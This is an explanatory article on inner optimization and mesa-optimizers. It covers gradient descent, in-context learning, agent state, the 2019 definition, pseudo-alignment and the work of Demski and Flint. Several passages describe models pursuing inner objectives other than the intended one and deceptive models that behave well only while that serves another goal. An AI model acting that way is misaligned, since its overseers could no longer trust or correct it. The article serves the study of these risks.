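# Inner optimization and adaptation in trained models: definitions, test cases and measurement

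## Training, deployment and what changes in each

Inner optimization is optimization that a model may run itself, after another optimization process has produced it. The outer process is training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model does well on a set of examples. Those numbers normally stay fixed during deployment, when the finished model is used. A deployed model may still compare possible answers, learn a task from a few examples or work towards an outcome over many steps. Researchers disagree about which of these activities count as optimization. They call a model that qualifies an inner optimizer, or a mesa-optimizer. Inner adaptation is a broader term for any improvement at the current task that happens while the model's numbers stay fixed.

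Much of the disagreement turns on what exactly changes inside a model, and when.

### Weights, activations and the forward pass

A neural network is a calculation built from many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by certain numbers, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights, also called parameters. The number a unit outputs is its activation, and one run of the calculation from input to output is a forward pass.

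*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) describes a network small enough to follow by hand. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Each unit outputs 1 if its total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Unit A's total is 1.5 minus the sum of the inputs, unit B's is the sum of the inputs minus 0.5, and unit C's is the sum of A's and B's outputs minus 1.5.

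When the inputs are 1 and 0, A and B each get a total of 0.5 and output 1, so C also gets 0.5 and outputs 1, which is correct. When the inputs are 1 and 1, A's total drops to −0.5, so A outputs 0 while B still outputs 1. C's total is then −0.5 and the network outputs 0, which is also correct. The nine weights are part of the model, so they were the same in both runs. The activations were different because each run computes its own from its inputs.

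The network depends on the step from "above zero" to 1. Hanada shows that without some such bend in the function, two layers of units collapse algebraically into one, and a single layer cannot do this task. With the step, a network can reproduce any logic circuit and so, in principle, any computer program, including programs that search through chess moves or fit a curve to data. Fixed weights could therefore encode a search algorithm or even a learning algorithm. Whether training ever produces such weights is a separate, empirical question.

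### How training sets the weights

Developers train a large network by choosing a loss function, a formula that turns the network's errors into a single number. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce that number.

For example, a model might have one weight, *w*, and predict by multiplying its input by *w*. If *w* starts at 1 and a training example pairs the input 2 with the correct answer 6, the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low. If the loss is half the squared error, it equals ½ × 4² = 8.

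The algorithm then needs the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as *w* changes. For this loss the slope is minus the error times the input, or −(4 × 2) = −8. The minus sign means that a larger *w* would give a smaller loss. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, by an amount that a small number called the learning rate controls. With a learning rate of 0.1:

new *w* = 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8

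The model now predicts 3.6 and the loss is 2.88. A second update takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 1.04, and further updates bring *w* ever closer to 3, where the error is zero. The steps have to be small, because a learning rate of 0.6 would have moved *w* from 1 to 5.8 in one step and raised the loss to 15.68.

Large networks have billions of weights and need vast numbers of examples, so computing the slope over all the data at every step would take too much computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the slope at each step from a new, small random batch of examples. In discussions of inner optimization, SGD is the usual outer optimizer, the process that selects the weights.

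The random batches can also help the weights move away from a point where they rely on a misleading feature. Hanada illustrates this with photographs of huskies. If several of them have snow in the background, the weights can settle at a point where snow counts as evidence of a dog. When a batch happens to contain none of those photographs, that resting point disappears and the weights can move on. But if every dog in the data stood in snow, a snow detector and a dog detector would have the same loss, so the loss alone could not separate them.

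In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a number called the reward instead of from correct answers. The model chooses an action, such as a move in a game, the situation changes, and eventually a formula or a human rater assigns the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Developers use this method to train game-playing systems and to further train language models that have already learned to predict text. For language models, the reward may depend on human ratings or on whether a piece of code passes its tests. The training algorithm uses the reward, but the finished model usually runs without it, and a model that earned high reward in training need not contain any representation of reward.

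### What still changes when the weights stay fixed

After training stops, the model's state is whatever still carries information from one step of its operation to the next, and it comes in several forms.

At each step, a recurrent network combines the new input with a memory, the activations left over from the previous step. A minimal example has a memory of one number, *m*, and replaces it at each step with half of *m* plus half of the new input. Both weights stay fixed at one half. Suppose *m* is the forecast of the next reading from a thermometer in a room that stays at 20 degrees. If *m* starts at 0, the forecast goes to 10, then 15, then 17.5, and the error halves at each step.

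The rule "half the old value plus half the new input" can also be written as "the old value plus half the error", which is exactly a gradient descent step on half the squared error with a learning rate of one half. The same arithmetic changed *w* in the earlier example, but here it changes an activation.

Most current language models are transformers, which do not have a loop of this sort. A transformer handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the whole preceding text, its context, available at every step. Its central mechanism is attention. For each token, the network scores the tokens before it for relevance and mixes information from the high-scoring ones into that token's activations. People often call these scores "attention weights", which is misleading because they are activations that the network computes anew for every text. When the model produces a token, the software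 around it adds the token to the context and runs another forward pass. The model's output thus becomes part of its state, so a calculation can take many more steps than one pass allows.

A transformer's predictions can improve as its context fills with more examples, an effect known as in-context learning. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on pairs of inputs and outputs from simple mathematical functions, drawing a new function for every sequence. The weights could not have stored the particular function in advance, so the model had to infer it from the examples in its context. They then fixed the weights and gave the models sequences that began with examples of a linear function and switched to a quadratic one. Error on the quadratic function fell as the models saw more quadratic examples, with diminishing returns, but was higher when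 more linear examples came before the switch.

These were tiny networks on artificial problems, so the size of the effect may differ in commercial systems. But old context can reduce accuracy in larger models too, so a change of state can make a model with fixed weights worse as well as better. Rød and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coleman and colleagues asked Vicuna-13B, a chatbot with 13 billion weights, questions about short stories. It answered every question correctly with one story in its context and about 75% with eight.

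Written notes last longest. Many deployed systems are agents, which are models with tools for actions such as running code or sending messages. Developers often give an agent files or a database to write to. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, the documentation for a hosting service, says that when an agent restarts, data in its database survives but variables held only in working memory are lost. A saved note can therefore affect what the agent does days later, even though its weights haven't changed.

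How much state an agent builds up depends partly on how long it works without stopping, and the longest stretches have grown quickly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median stretch in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

By the autumn of 2026, some runs were far longer. An executive at the marketing company Monks describes coding agents that worked unsupervised for 36 to 48 hours in Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* describes an eight-day project in which one of Anthropic's models coordinated more than 1,000 agents to build a prototype operating system, though any single agent may have run for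 much less time.

All of these are clock times. Many well-known figures for AI systems instead measure how long the same work would take a person. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of the company's agents at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. An agent might finish such a task in ten minutes or take all night.

A system whose weights never change can still get better at a task as it proceeds. The one-number memory gets better at forecasting the temperature, but few people would call it an optimizer. An agent that spends a day on a software fault, writes down which repairs failed and stops repeating them also has fixed weights. If there is a line between the two, it must depend on what the state does, and researchers draw it in different places, which is why their definitions compete.

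### Searching, improving and having a goal

Discussions of such systems often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that the model searches for answers, meaning that it generates or compares candidates and keeps those that score well. The second is that it improves with experience, meaning that it does better later in a run because of what happened earlier in it. The third is that it pursues a goal of its own, meaning that it steers towards an outcome fixed inside it, whatever its current user asks for. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two, as some ordinary devices do.

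A satellite navigation unit searches by comparing many routes and choosing the quickest. The simplest kind doesn't learn from its journeys, so with the same map it will search the same way tomorrow. The driver, not the unit, chooses the destination and drives the car there.

A car's range display, which estimates how many miles are left in the tank, improves with experience. It averages recent fuel consumption, so its estimates fit a new driver better after a few hundred miles. It doesn't compare candidates or steer towards any outcome.

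A hotel-room thermostat that the management has locked at 19 degrees has a goal but does not search or improve. If a guest opens a window in January, it turns the heating up, whatever temperature the guest prefers. It corrects errors as they arise without comparing plans, and it does not get better with use. The management chose the target, but for predicting what the thermostat will do, it matters more that the target is now inside the device, which follows it without further instruction. If the goal were really the management's, any goal in a trained model would likewise belong to the training process.

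A coding agent may well combine these properties. It can try several repairs and keep the one that passes the tests, use the morning's error messages to do better in the afternoon, and do both while working on a task its user set. But each property needs its own evidence. The experiment by Rød and colleagues shows improvement from examples. It doesn't show whether anything inside those networks compares candidate functions, and it provides no evidence about goals. Similarly, a researcher who found a search procedure inside a model would still have to find out what the search selects for, and whether that came from the user's request or from training.

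The distinction matters for safety because most checks on the training process end when training ends. Developers can inspect the data, the loss and the reward, and test the finished weights on held-out examples. A deployed agent's behavior also depends on state that builds up later, in situations that may not resemble any of the tests. Two copies of a model with identical weights can behave differently on the third day of a job because their notes differ. Anthropic concluded from its usage data that effective oversight of agents will need new ways of monitoring them after deployment.

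## The 2019 definition: searching internally for an explicit objective

The best-known definition of an inner optimizer requires internal search but not improvement with experience. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of candidates for those that score well on an objective function it represents explicitly. An objective function is a formula that gives each candidate a score. A trained model that meets this definition is a mesa-optimizer, or inner optimizer.

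### The definition clause by clause

"Internally" means that the search must happen inside the system as it runs. SGD's search through possible weights does not count as a search by the model, just as a furniture designer's comparison of forty sketches does not count as a search by the finished chair.

The candidates can be outputs, plans, strategies or policies (a policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation). For the satellite navigation unit in the previous section, the candidates are routes and the score is travel time. The unit meets the whole definition, since a programmer could point to the line of code that adds up the minutes. It is an optimizer but not an inner one, because people wrote its search procedure rather than finding it through training. The locked thermostat is not an optimizer, because it never compares candidates.

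The paper does not specify how a search must proceed. It counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible weights, yet gradient descent only adjusts a single set of weights and never lists alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues posted a version of the paper's second part online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, and one reader commented there that even standard learning algorithms did not look like search. "Search" can mean comparing alternatives or improving a single candidate step by step, and a network might do one without the other.

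Explicit representation is the hardest part of the definition to apply. A network would have to hold its objective somewhere in its weights or activations, and the paper gives no test for recognizing it. If researchers find an activation that rises whenever a planned route is good, it could be the score the network uses to choose a route, or a by-product with no effect on the choice. To find out, they would at least have to alter the activation and see whether the choice changes.

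### Why the definition concerns structure and not behavior

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimized to do, which they call its purpose, from what it optimizes for, which they call its goal. Every trained model has a purpose, but it may not have a goal. They give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle, although it was the designer, not the cap, who compared ways of doing that.

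The example comes from Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, who credits Abram Demski with the idea. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan argues against definitions based only on results. Under such a definition, a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. The cap meets this definition. A defender could rule it out because a cap is easier to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. Filan therefore added the human liver, which is hard to describe simply. Without a working liver, Filan would earn nothing, so the liver meets the definition of an optimizer of Filan's bank balance.

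A test based on results can also miss real optimizers, as Filan later argued in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. For example, a chess program might have an identical backup that takes over if the first copy stops. Deleting the first copy would not change the result of any game, even though that copy uses search to choose every move it plays.

An image classifier is closer to the systems that worry safety researchers. Training optimizes it for low error, but Hubinger and colleagues hold that classifiers do not, in general, optimize anything themselves. This is less obvious than it looks, because a typical classifier scores every possible label and outputs the one with the highest score. With a thousand labels, that could loosely be called a search through a thousand candidates. To exclude the classifier from the definition, one has to treat the scores as the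 network's answer rather than the result of testing each label against a stored objective.

The paper's example of a network that does optimize is TreeQN, which Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) trained on a box-pushing task and several Atari video games in *TreeQN and ATreeC*. TreeQN first turns the screen into a list of numbers representing the current situation. For each available action, it predicts the next such list and the immediate reward, then repeats this from each prediction. With four actions and two steps of look-ahead, it predicts 4 situations and then 16 more. It estimates the value of these situations and passes the values back up the tree to score each first action by what it could lead to. It combines the values using an average that gives more weight to the best branches, because with a strict maximum the network would learn only from the winning branch.

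The candidates in TreeQN are sequences of actions, and identifiable parts of the network predict reward and value. But Farquhar and colleagues built the tree into the network, so TreeQN is an optimizer by design. Hubinger and colleagues use it to illustrate what a network without a built-in tree might learn to do.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that TreeQN can also be seen as a network with no real model of the game, which simply applies the same weights repeatedly in a tree-shaped pattern. Their basic training method doesn't force the predicted situations to match the ones that would really follow. Extra training on the real rewards improved its play, but their method of tying predicted situations to real ones did not help. They left open the problem of producing reliably readable plans. So although they had designed every connection themselves, they could not be certain that the network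 was comparing plans in the ordinary sense.

In an interview on AXRP, Filan's podcast, Hubinger explained why the definition is based on internal structure rather than behavior, even though internal structure is so hard to read. A model that searches and a model that follows a large set of rules of thumb can behave identically throughout training, then very differently on unfamiliar inputs. A developer therefore cannot tell from training behavior alone which kind of model they have.

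Hubinger also wanted to estimate how often training will produce optimizers. When several models fit the data equally well, which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendencies to favor some solutions over others. Many training processes favor simple solutions, so it matters whether optimizers are simple, and nobody can tell without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside.

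Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behavior, and that researchers could say little about the insides of networks. Hubinger agreed with both points. The definition suited Hubinger's question, but the available tools were less suited to answering it. Filan had already given a practical reason to want such a definition, though. If the harm comes from running a dangerous optimizer, developers need to be able to recognize one before they run it.

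### Outer, inner and behavioral objectives

Once a model does its own optimizing, there is more than one objective. The outer objective, or base objective, is the criterion by which training selects the weights, such as average reward. The inner objective, or mesa-objective, is the criterion an inner optimizer uses to choose among its own candidates. It is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training, not one that a programmer wrote.

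The behavioral objective is the goal an observer would infer from what the system does. Hubinger and colleagues define it formally as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from actions to the reward they appear to maximize, would recover. Any object has a behavioral objective in this sense. For example, a bottle cap maximizes a function that equals 1 if the cap does exactly what it does and 0 otherwise, but knowing this doesn't help predict what the cap will do.

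The paper uses a maze example to show how the inner and outer objectives can differ. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where every door is red. The outer objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, while another function gives 1 for reaching anything red. The two agree in every training maze, so an agent that aims at either will get the maximum reward. The testers then use mazes that contain blue doors and other objects that are red. An agent that aims at doors still goes to the door, and the paper calls an inner optimizer of this kind robustly aligned. An agent that aims at red things navigates just as skillfully to a red object. The paper calls this pseudo-alignment, because the inner objective matched the outer one only on the training data. The agent may also get lost, in which case the testers learn little about its aim.

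If the agent goes to the red object, an observer learns a lot about its behavioral objective, but the agent may have no inner objective. In a simple maze, a network that always turns towards the largest patch of red would end up in the same place without comparing any routes. The test can therefore reveal a bad goal, or something that behaves like one, without showing that the agent is an inner optimizer.

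The paper sums up the relation between the objectives in two lines, here with "outer" and "inner" in place of "base" and "mesa":

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[O_outer(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_inner(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the weights, π for a policy and E for an average over situations, while "argmax" means the choice that makes what follows as large as possible. In the second line, an inner optimizer with weights θ picks the policy that does best on its inner objective. In the first, training picks the weights whose policy does best on the outer objective. The inner objective doesn't appear in the first line at all, so training acts on it only through the policy it leads to. (The formula assumes, unrealistically, that the inner optimizer always finds its best policy.)

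This is why a poor inner objective can survive training even when the data contain evidence against it. In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the outer objective rewards light. One agent wants to press the button and another wants the lamp on, so both press the button as often as they can. The delay before each reward shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training favors neither agent because they behave the same way.

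Hubinger and colleagues define the inner alignment problem as closing the gap between the outer and inner objectives, and the outer alignment problem as closing the gap between the outer objective and what the programmers want. A developer could solve either problem without solving the other.

### Mesa-optimization, meta-optimization and daemons

The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimizer sits a level below the training process instead of a level above it. In meta-optimization, engineers deliberately train a system to optimize, for instance by tuning another system's gradient descent. In mesa-optimization, the task can be anything, such as playing a game or predicting text, and training produces a model that optimizes because optimizing helps with that task.

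Hubinger and colleagues also apply the term "inner optimizer" to the whole network when it runs an optimization process, and warn against picturing a small agent inside it. One reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* found this hard to reconcile with another passage, which suggests that a system able to reason about how people optimize could reuse the same machinery for its own optimization. The reader argued that a network that uses this machinery sometimes to predict people and sometimes to make plans seems to contain an optimizer rather than be one. The reply was that such a network would have learned the machinery and could use it for any purpose. This explains where the machinery came from, but not whether the label belongs to the whole network or to a part of it.

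The idea of an agent within a system came from earlier discussions. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a mailing-list thread by Wei Dai. It dates the Arbital article that set out the term, also titled *Optimization daemons*, to about 2016. The Arbital article describes how heavily optimizing a system can turn it into an optimizer, or "daemon", with aims of its own. It calls humans the daemons of natural selection and imagines a future AI system falling under the control of a daemon that has arisen inside it. It also suggests that some systems, such as a three-layer non-recurrent network with fewer than a trillion units, are too limited for this to happen. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the term because of its human overtones.

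"Risks from Learned Optimization" still uses the comparison with evolution. To a first approximation, natural selection favors organisms that spread their genes, so it acts as an outer optimizer with genetic fitness as its objective. Most organisms, such as plants, rely on responses that evolution has already tuned. Human brains also make plans that serve human goals. People build computers, which evolution never selected anyone to do, and some decide not to have children. That decision can be good by the person's own standards but very bad for their genetic fitness.

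Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison with evolution as an "evocative analogy" that they do not expect to survive close scrutiny. They note, for example, that evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. Evolution also arguably isn't an optimizer under their own definition, because nothing in nature stores a formula for fitness and scores organisms against it. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, an essay that takes up the 2019 definition, argues that people should be much more careful about using evolution as a guide to how advanced AI will develop. The analogy makes it plausible that selection for one objective can produce a planner with another, but it does not show how often gradient descent will do so.

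### A toy model of when inner search pays

Whether training produces inner optimizers depends partly on whether they perform better than the alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues address this with a simple model that treats optimization as a quantity to be divided between training and the trained system.

*Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* measures optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the remaining options. Picking one option out of eight takes three halvings, or 3 bits. It is less clear how to count halvings for gradient descent, as one reader complained. Another reader suggested asking what share of all possible weight settings would do at least as well as the trained model. If that share is one in 1,024, training has supplied 10 bits.

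The model has four ingredients:

- *N* is the number of different environments the system has to handle, such as different mazes.
- *P* is the total optimization power of training.
- *x* is the optimization power that the finished model applies to each environment it meets.
- *f*(*x*) is the share of *P* that training must spend to build a model capable of *x* bits of search.

Whatever training has left, *P* − *f*(*x*), goes into tuning the model's ready-made responses. The model assumes that each environment needs a completely different policy, so tuning for one does nothing for the others and each gets only 1/*N* of the total. Search works differently. A model that searches can apply all *x* bits to whichever environment it is in. If training picks the best value of *x*, the result is:

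x\* = argmax over x of [(P − f(x))/N + x], with f(x) no greater than P

For example, suppose that *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is 10*x*², so that each additional bit of search takes more training to build than the last. The total for each environment is (1,000 − 10*x*²)/*N* + *x*. Its slope with respect to *x* is 1 − 20*x*/*N*, which reaches zero at *x* = *N*/20. Search can't exceed 10 bits, because a 10-bit searcher uses all 1,000 bits of training.

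| Environments (*N*) | Best amount of search (*x*\*) | Training spent on building the search | Tuning per environment | Total per environment | Total with no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 499.95 | 500.05 | 500 |
| 100 | 5 | 250 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With two environments, nearly all the optimization comes from tuning rather than search. With a hundred, the best split puts a quarter of training into building a searcher. With two hundred, all of training goes into the searcher, and each environment gets twice as much optimization as tuning alone could provide. Beyond that, *x*\* stays at 10 while the value of tuning keeps falling. This fits the comparison with living things, in which plants rely on tuned responses and animals with brains can work out what to do in a place their ancestors never saw.

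Much of this depends on the assumption that every environment needs its own policy. A little shared structure removes most of the pressure towards search. If a tenth of all tuning helps everywhere, as learning to recognize walls would help in any maze, only the rest must be divided among the environments. With 200 environments, the best amount of search, *x*\*, then falls from 10 bits to about 0.48. Adding more environments barely raises it, because *x*\* cannot exceed 0.5.

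Real tasks often have a lot in common. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* pointed to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that did well on many tasks by applying the same text-prediction policy to all of them. At the other extreme, another reader described a game in which players take turns adding the letter A or B to a string, and a hash function scrambles the string after each turn. After ten turns, a single bit of the result decides who wins. The scrambling leaves no pattern that tuning could exploit, so a player can do little except try the 1,024 possible sequences. The person debating this reader, who thought that rules of thumb could achieve any level of performance, replied that the claim had been about realistic tasks, and admitted to not knowing how to define those.

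Another difficulty is that the cost function *f*(*x*) does not depend on what the environments are like. One commenter called this assumption plainly false. For example, finding the longest path through a network is very hard in general, but easy if all the links run one way and never form a loop. A good searcher has to exploit facts like these, and they have to come from training. Hubinger and colleagues accepted that the cost varies, but thought the model would hold if environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need.

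Gradient descent moves through small improvements, but Hubinger and colleagues note that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it brings any benefit. In the example above, suppose that any search takes an extra 300 bits to set up. With 100 environments, the best searcher now yields 9.5 bits in total, less than the 10 that tuning provides alone. With 200 environments, search still yields more than tuning alone. Even when search would do better, gradient descent may never find it if every partial version makes the model worse.

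"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The model gives a reason to expect more inner search as tasks become more varied, other things being equal, but we can't use it to work out how varied they must be. A separate objection, that searching at run time wastes computation that training could save, challenges the premise that search is worth having.

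### Short programs and fast programs

Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument that doesn't depend on having many environments. Training tends to favor simple models, partly because of penalties on large weights, designs that reuse the same weights in several places, and limited network size. A search procedure can be a very compact way to store good behavior.

Writing out the route through a maze with 10,000 junctions, each offering a left or a right turn, takes 10,000 bits. A program that explores any maze until it finds the exit might take 4,000 bits, and it doesn't get longer when the maze does. A process that looks for the shortest successful program would therefore select the exploring program, even though training contained only one maze. Labels assigned at random to pictures have no structure to compress, so search would not help to store them.

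The argument shows that a general method can be shorter than a list of answers, but that method need not be a search. In many mazes, a person can reach the exit by keeping one hand on the wall. That rule is shorter than a program for comparing routes, and it uses no candidate routes or explicit objective. Real training processes also don't directly select the shortest program, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is less clear how strongly these processes would favor an inner optimizer.

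A preference for fast programs should have the opposite effect. Search takes time when the model runs, so a penalty on computing time favors working out good responses in advance, during training. This suggests a possible safety measure, for which the paper draws on *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018) by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Christiano asked whether the smallest possible circuit that solves a problem could contain a daemon, which solves the problem only because doing so serves some other goal. He suspected that it could not. If the daemon always reasons about whether to solve the problem and always concludes that it should, a smaller circuit could skip that reasoning and just solve the problem.

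Hubinger soon argued against relying on this. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) considers a task so varied that the smallest circuit for it has to search over models, in effect doing machine learning. The fastest search may not find the fastest model, so it could turn up a deceptive one, which behaves well only while that serves another goal. The argument holds only if learning is the most efficient solution for some tasks and goes wrong on at least one of them.

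From the start, Hubinger and colleagues called a time penalty a "double-edged sword". It may make inner optimizers rarer, but those that do arise are more likely to have the wrong objective, because a rough substitute often takes less computation than the intended objective. For example, evolution gave people a dislike of pain, which is simple to act on. A child who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce the chance of having children twenty years later.

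State also affects this balance, because a model that can store intermediate results can spread a long calculation over many steps, which makes search more practical. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described a network that keeps state from one episode of its task to the next as "completely hypothetical". Deployed agents now do something very similar when they save notes to a database and read them back days later.

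### The authors' reservations

Hubinger and colleagues did not claim to have found an inner optimizer. They expected the phenomenon mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and thought any given model would be hard to check, partly because networks were difficult to interpret. They also wrote that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" existed. Researchers can use their definition to decide what kind of thing to look for, but it isn't exact enough for a program to check a network against it. In a later review of the bottle-cap post, Filan reported knowing of no definition that let people determine from a system's mechanism whether it is an optimizer, which was the kind of definition requested in the post.

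Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that consistently push the world towards some unsafe outcome. Much of their case for concern depends on the assumption that a system that searches will have a coherent objective of this kind. In a footnote, they add the reservation that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for such an objective.

A thermostat steers towards an outcome without searching, while a navigation unit searches without any lasting aim. A researcher who finds no search in a network therefore can't conclude that it has no goal. Search and goals might be harder to separate in more capable systems, and some critics doubt that even humans, the paper's main example of inner optimizers, have the single explicit objective the definition requires.

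## Searching at run time versus using solutions stored by training

The 2019 definition depends on search but does not specify what counts as search. Soon after the paper appeared, Abram Demski argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use "optimization" for two different things, and that the definition covers only one of them.

### Selection and control

A selection process can produce any candidate, evaluate it and try again, and only the final choice matters. For example, a route planner can consider a route through the city center, calculate that it would take 50 minutes and discard it without anyone having to drive it.

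A controller gets only one attempt. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile. Every turn changes the missile's position and what it can do next, and it can't go back and try a different turn.

A thermostat is a much simpler controller. It stores its target temperature in one place, but a controller with many sensors and many ways of correcting errors might have no single part that represents its target. A guided missile may even have a simple model of the world, which tracks the target's position, and use a formula to work out how to steer. Such a missile would calculate how to reach an explicit objective and still fall outside the 2019 definition, because it compares no alternatives. (Demski was not sure how real missiles work.)

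Powerful controllers often contain a selection process. A chess program is a controller because it has to play each game without taking moves back, but it chooses each move by comparing many possible continuations. The selection process can succeed while the controller fails. If a self-driving car's map shows a bridge that has since collapsed, its route planner may correctly pick the best route on the map, and the car will still get stuck at the river.

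*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, an essay by John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, instead distinguishes searching among things directly from searching a representation of them. Someone choosing a rock by weight can compare the rocks on a balance scale, or they can weigh each rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search the spreadsheet. The second method works only if the spreadsheet is accurate and the person can match its rows to the right rocks.

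Demski's distinction affects attempts to measure optimization in bits. A route planner narrows down a list of candidate routes, but a guided missile has no such list. Calculating how unlikely a hit was requires an assumption about what the missile would have done without guidance, such as flying straight or tumbling, and each assumption gives a different number.

Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control precise and found problems with all of them. Perfect feedback doesn't separate the two, because SGD is selection even though it evaluates weights on small random batches, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. Defining a controller as something whose choices affect its later options also fails, because it excludes a gambler choosing between slot machines with fixed odds. The gambler is a controller because every pull costs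 real money, even though it leaves the odds unchanged.

The best candidate for the difference between selection and control was that only the end result matters in selection, while every step matters in control. But natural selection, a standard example of selection, doesn't fit this distinction because it has no separate trial period before the results start to matter. Demski eventually suggested that selection and control might be two ways of analyzing a system, and that some systems, such as chess programs, need both.

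### Searchers, controllers and the steps between them

In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski applied the distinction to trained models. A mesa-searcher runs an internal search and meets the 2019 definition. A mesa-controller steers effectively towards an objective by any method, including search, thermostat-like correction or a store of memorized tricks. Demski preferred the broader category of mesa-controller because two equally effective models with the same bad objective do the same harm, however they work internally.

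Many people worry less about controllers that don't search, because they see no reason for training to give a network good strategies for an objective it was not trained on. Demski replied that realistic networks compress their strategies into general rules, which can extend to new situations in the wrong way.

Demski also argued that "search" is too ambiguous to mark a boundary, because methods form a continuum from brute-force search to a lookup table. To illustrate, suppose a farmer wants a rectangular pen of 200 square meters against a long wall, so only three sides need a fence. If the pen extends *d* meters from the wall, it runs 200/*d* meters along it, and the fence is 2*d* + 200/*d* meters long. The farmer wants to find the *d* that minimizes this length.

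1. Brute-force search calculates the length of fence for every whole number of meters from 1 to 200 and keeps the shortest. The best depth is 10 meters, with 40 meters of fence.
2. Heuristic search uses shortcuts to try fewer candidates. It might start with depths of 5, 10 and 15, which need 50, 40 and 43.3 meters of fence, and then check 9 and 11, which are both slightly worse than 10. It finishes after five candidates.
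3. Newton's method uses the fact that the slope of the fence length is zero at the best depth, which here means that *d*² = 100. It replaces each guess *d* with the average of *d* and 100/*d*. Starting from 5, the guesses are 12.5, 10.25 and 10.003. It never calculates a length of fence.
4. Calculus solves the same condition for any area *A* and gives a best depth of √(*A*/2). For 200 square meters, this is √100 = 10, with no guesses to improve.
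5. A decision tree asks a few simple questions. For example, it might give 5 meters for areas under 100, 10 meters for areas from 100 to 300 and 15 meters for anything larger.
6. A lookup table has a row that pairs 200 square meters with 10 meters.

The first method clearly meets the 2019 definition and the last clearly doesn't, but the point where the definition stops applying is unclear. Newton's method goes through a series of candidates without scoring them. The calculus formula has no candidates, although the person who derived it used the objective. A computer evaluating the formula might still find the square root iteratively, by repeated guesses.

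The methods differ more when the problem changes. For a pen of 150 square meters, the first four come within 3 centimeters of the shortest possible fence. The decision tree uses about 36 centimeters too much, and the table has no answer unless someone has added a row. If the front of the fence must be made of a more expensive material, the brute-force searcher needs only a new formula for the cost, while the table needs new answers in every row. A system is retargetable if, like the searcher, it can optimize a different objective when only the part that specifies the objective changes.

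Demski proposed counting all the methods on this continuum as possible mesa-controllers. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the term would then cover any highly competent policy. A commenter suggested just calling such models competent policies and saying whether a particular one searches or learns.

In response, Demski excluded systems that are "totally myopic". Such a system might, for example, choose each answer purely as a response to the current question. Even if its answers are bad, it doesn't systematically steer the world in any direction.

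Demski did not settle on a definition of "totally myopic", and it is hard to find one that works. A test based on looking ahead would exclude the thermostat, a standard example of a controller, because it reacts only to the current temperature. A test based on lasting effects would include the thermostat, but it would have to specify which effects count as steering. It would also exclude some searchers, such as a model that finds the best pen by brute force and then stops, because that model doesn't steer anything.

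### Systems that return to a target

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines optimization by behavior instead. Its "optimizing system" includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. The system tends to move from a broad set of starting states, its basin of attraction, into a smaller set of target states, even when something disturbs it along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts with an estimate of 1 and adjusts it to reduce (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running, the next step changes it to 2.916 and later steps bring it back to about 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The basin doesn't include every value, though, and overwriting the estimate with −1 would send it to −1.414 instead.

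By this standard, a thermostat and its room form an optimizing system, since the temperature recovers after someone opens a window. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, as does a tree, which can grow back after someone cuts through its trunk. None of these meets the 2019 definition. A satellite doesn't qualify under either definition, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. Nor does a bottle cap, since water outside the bottle doesn't tend to go back in.

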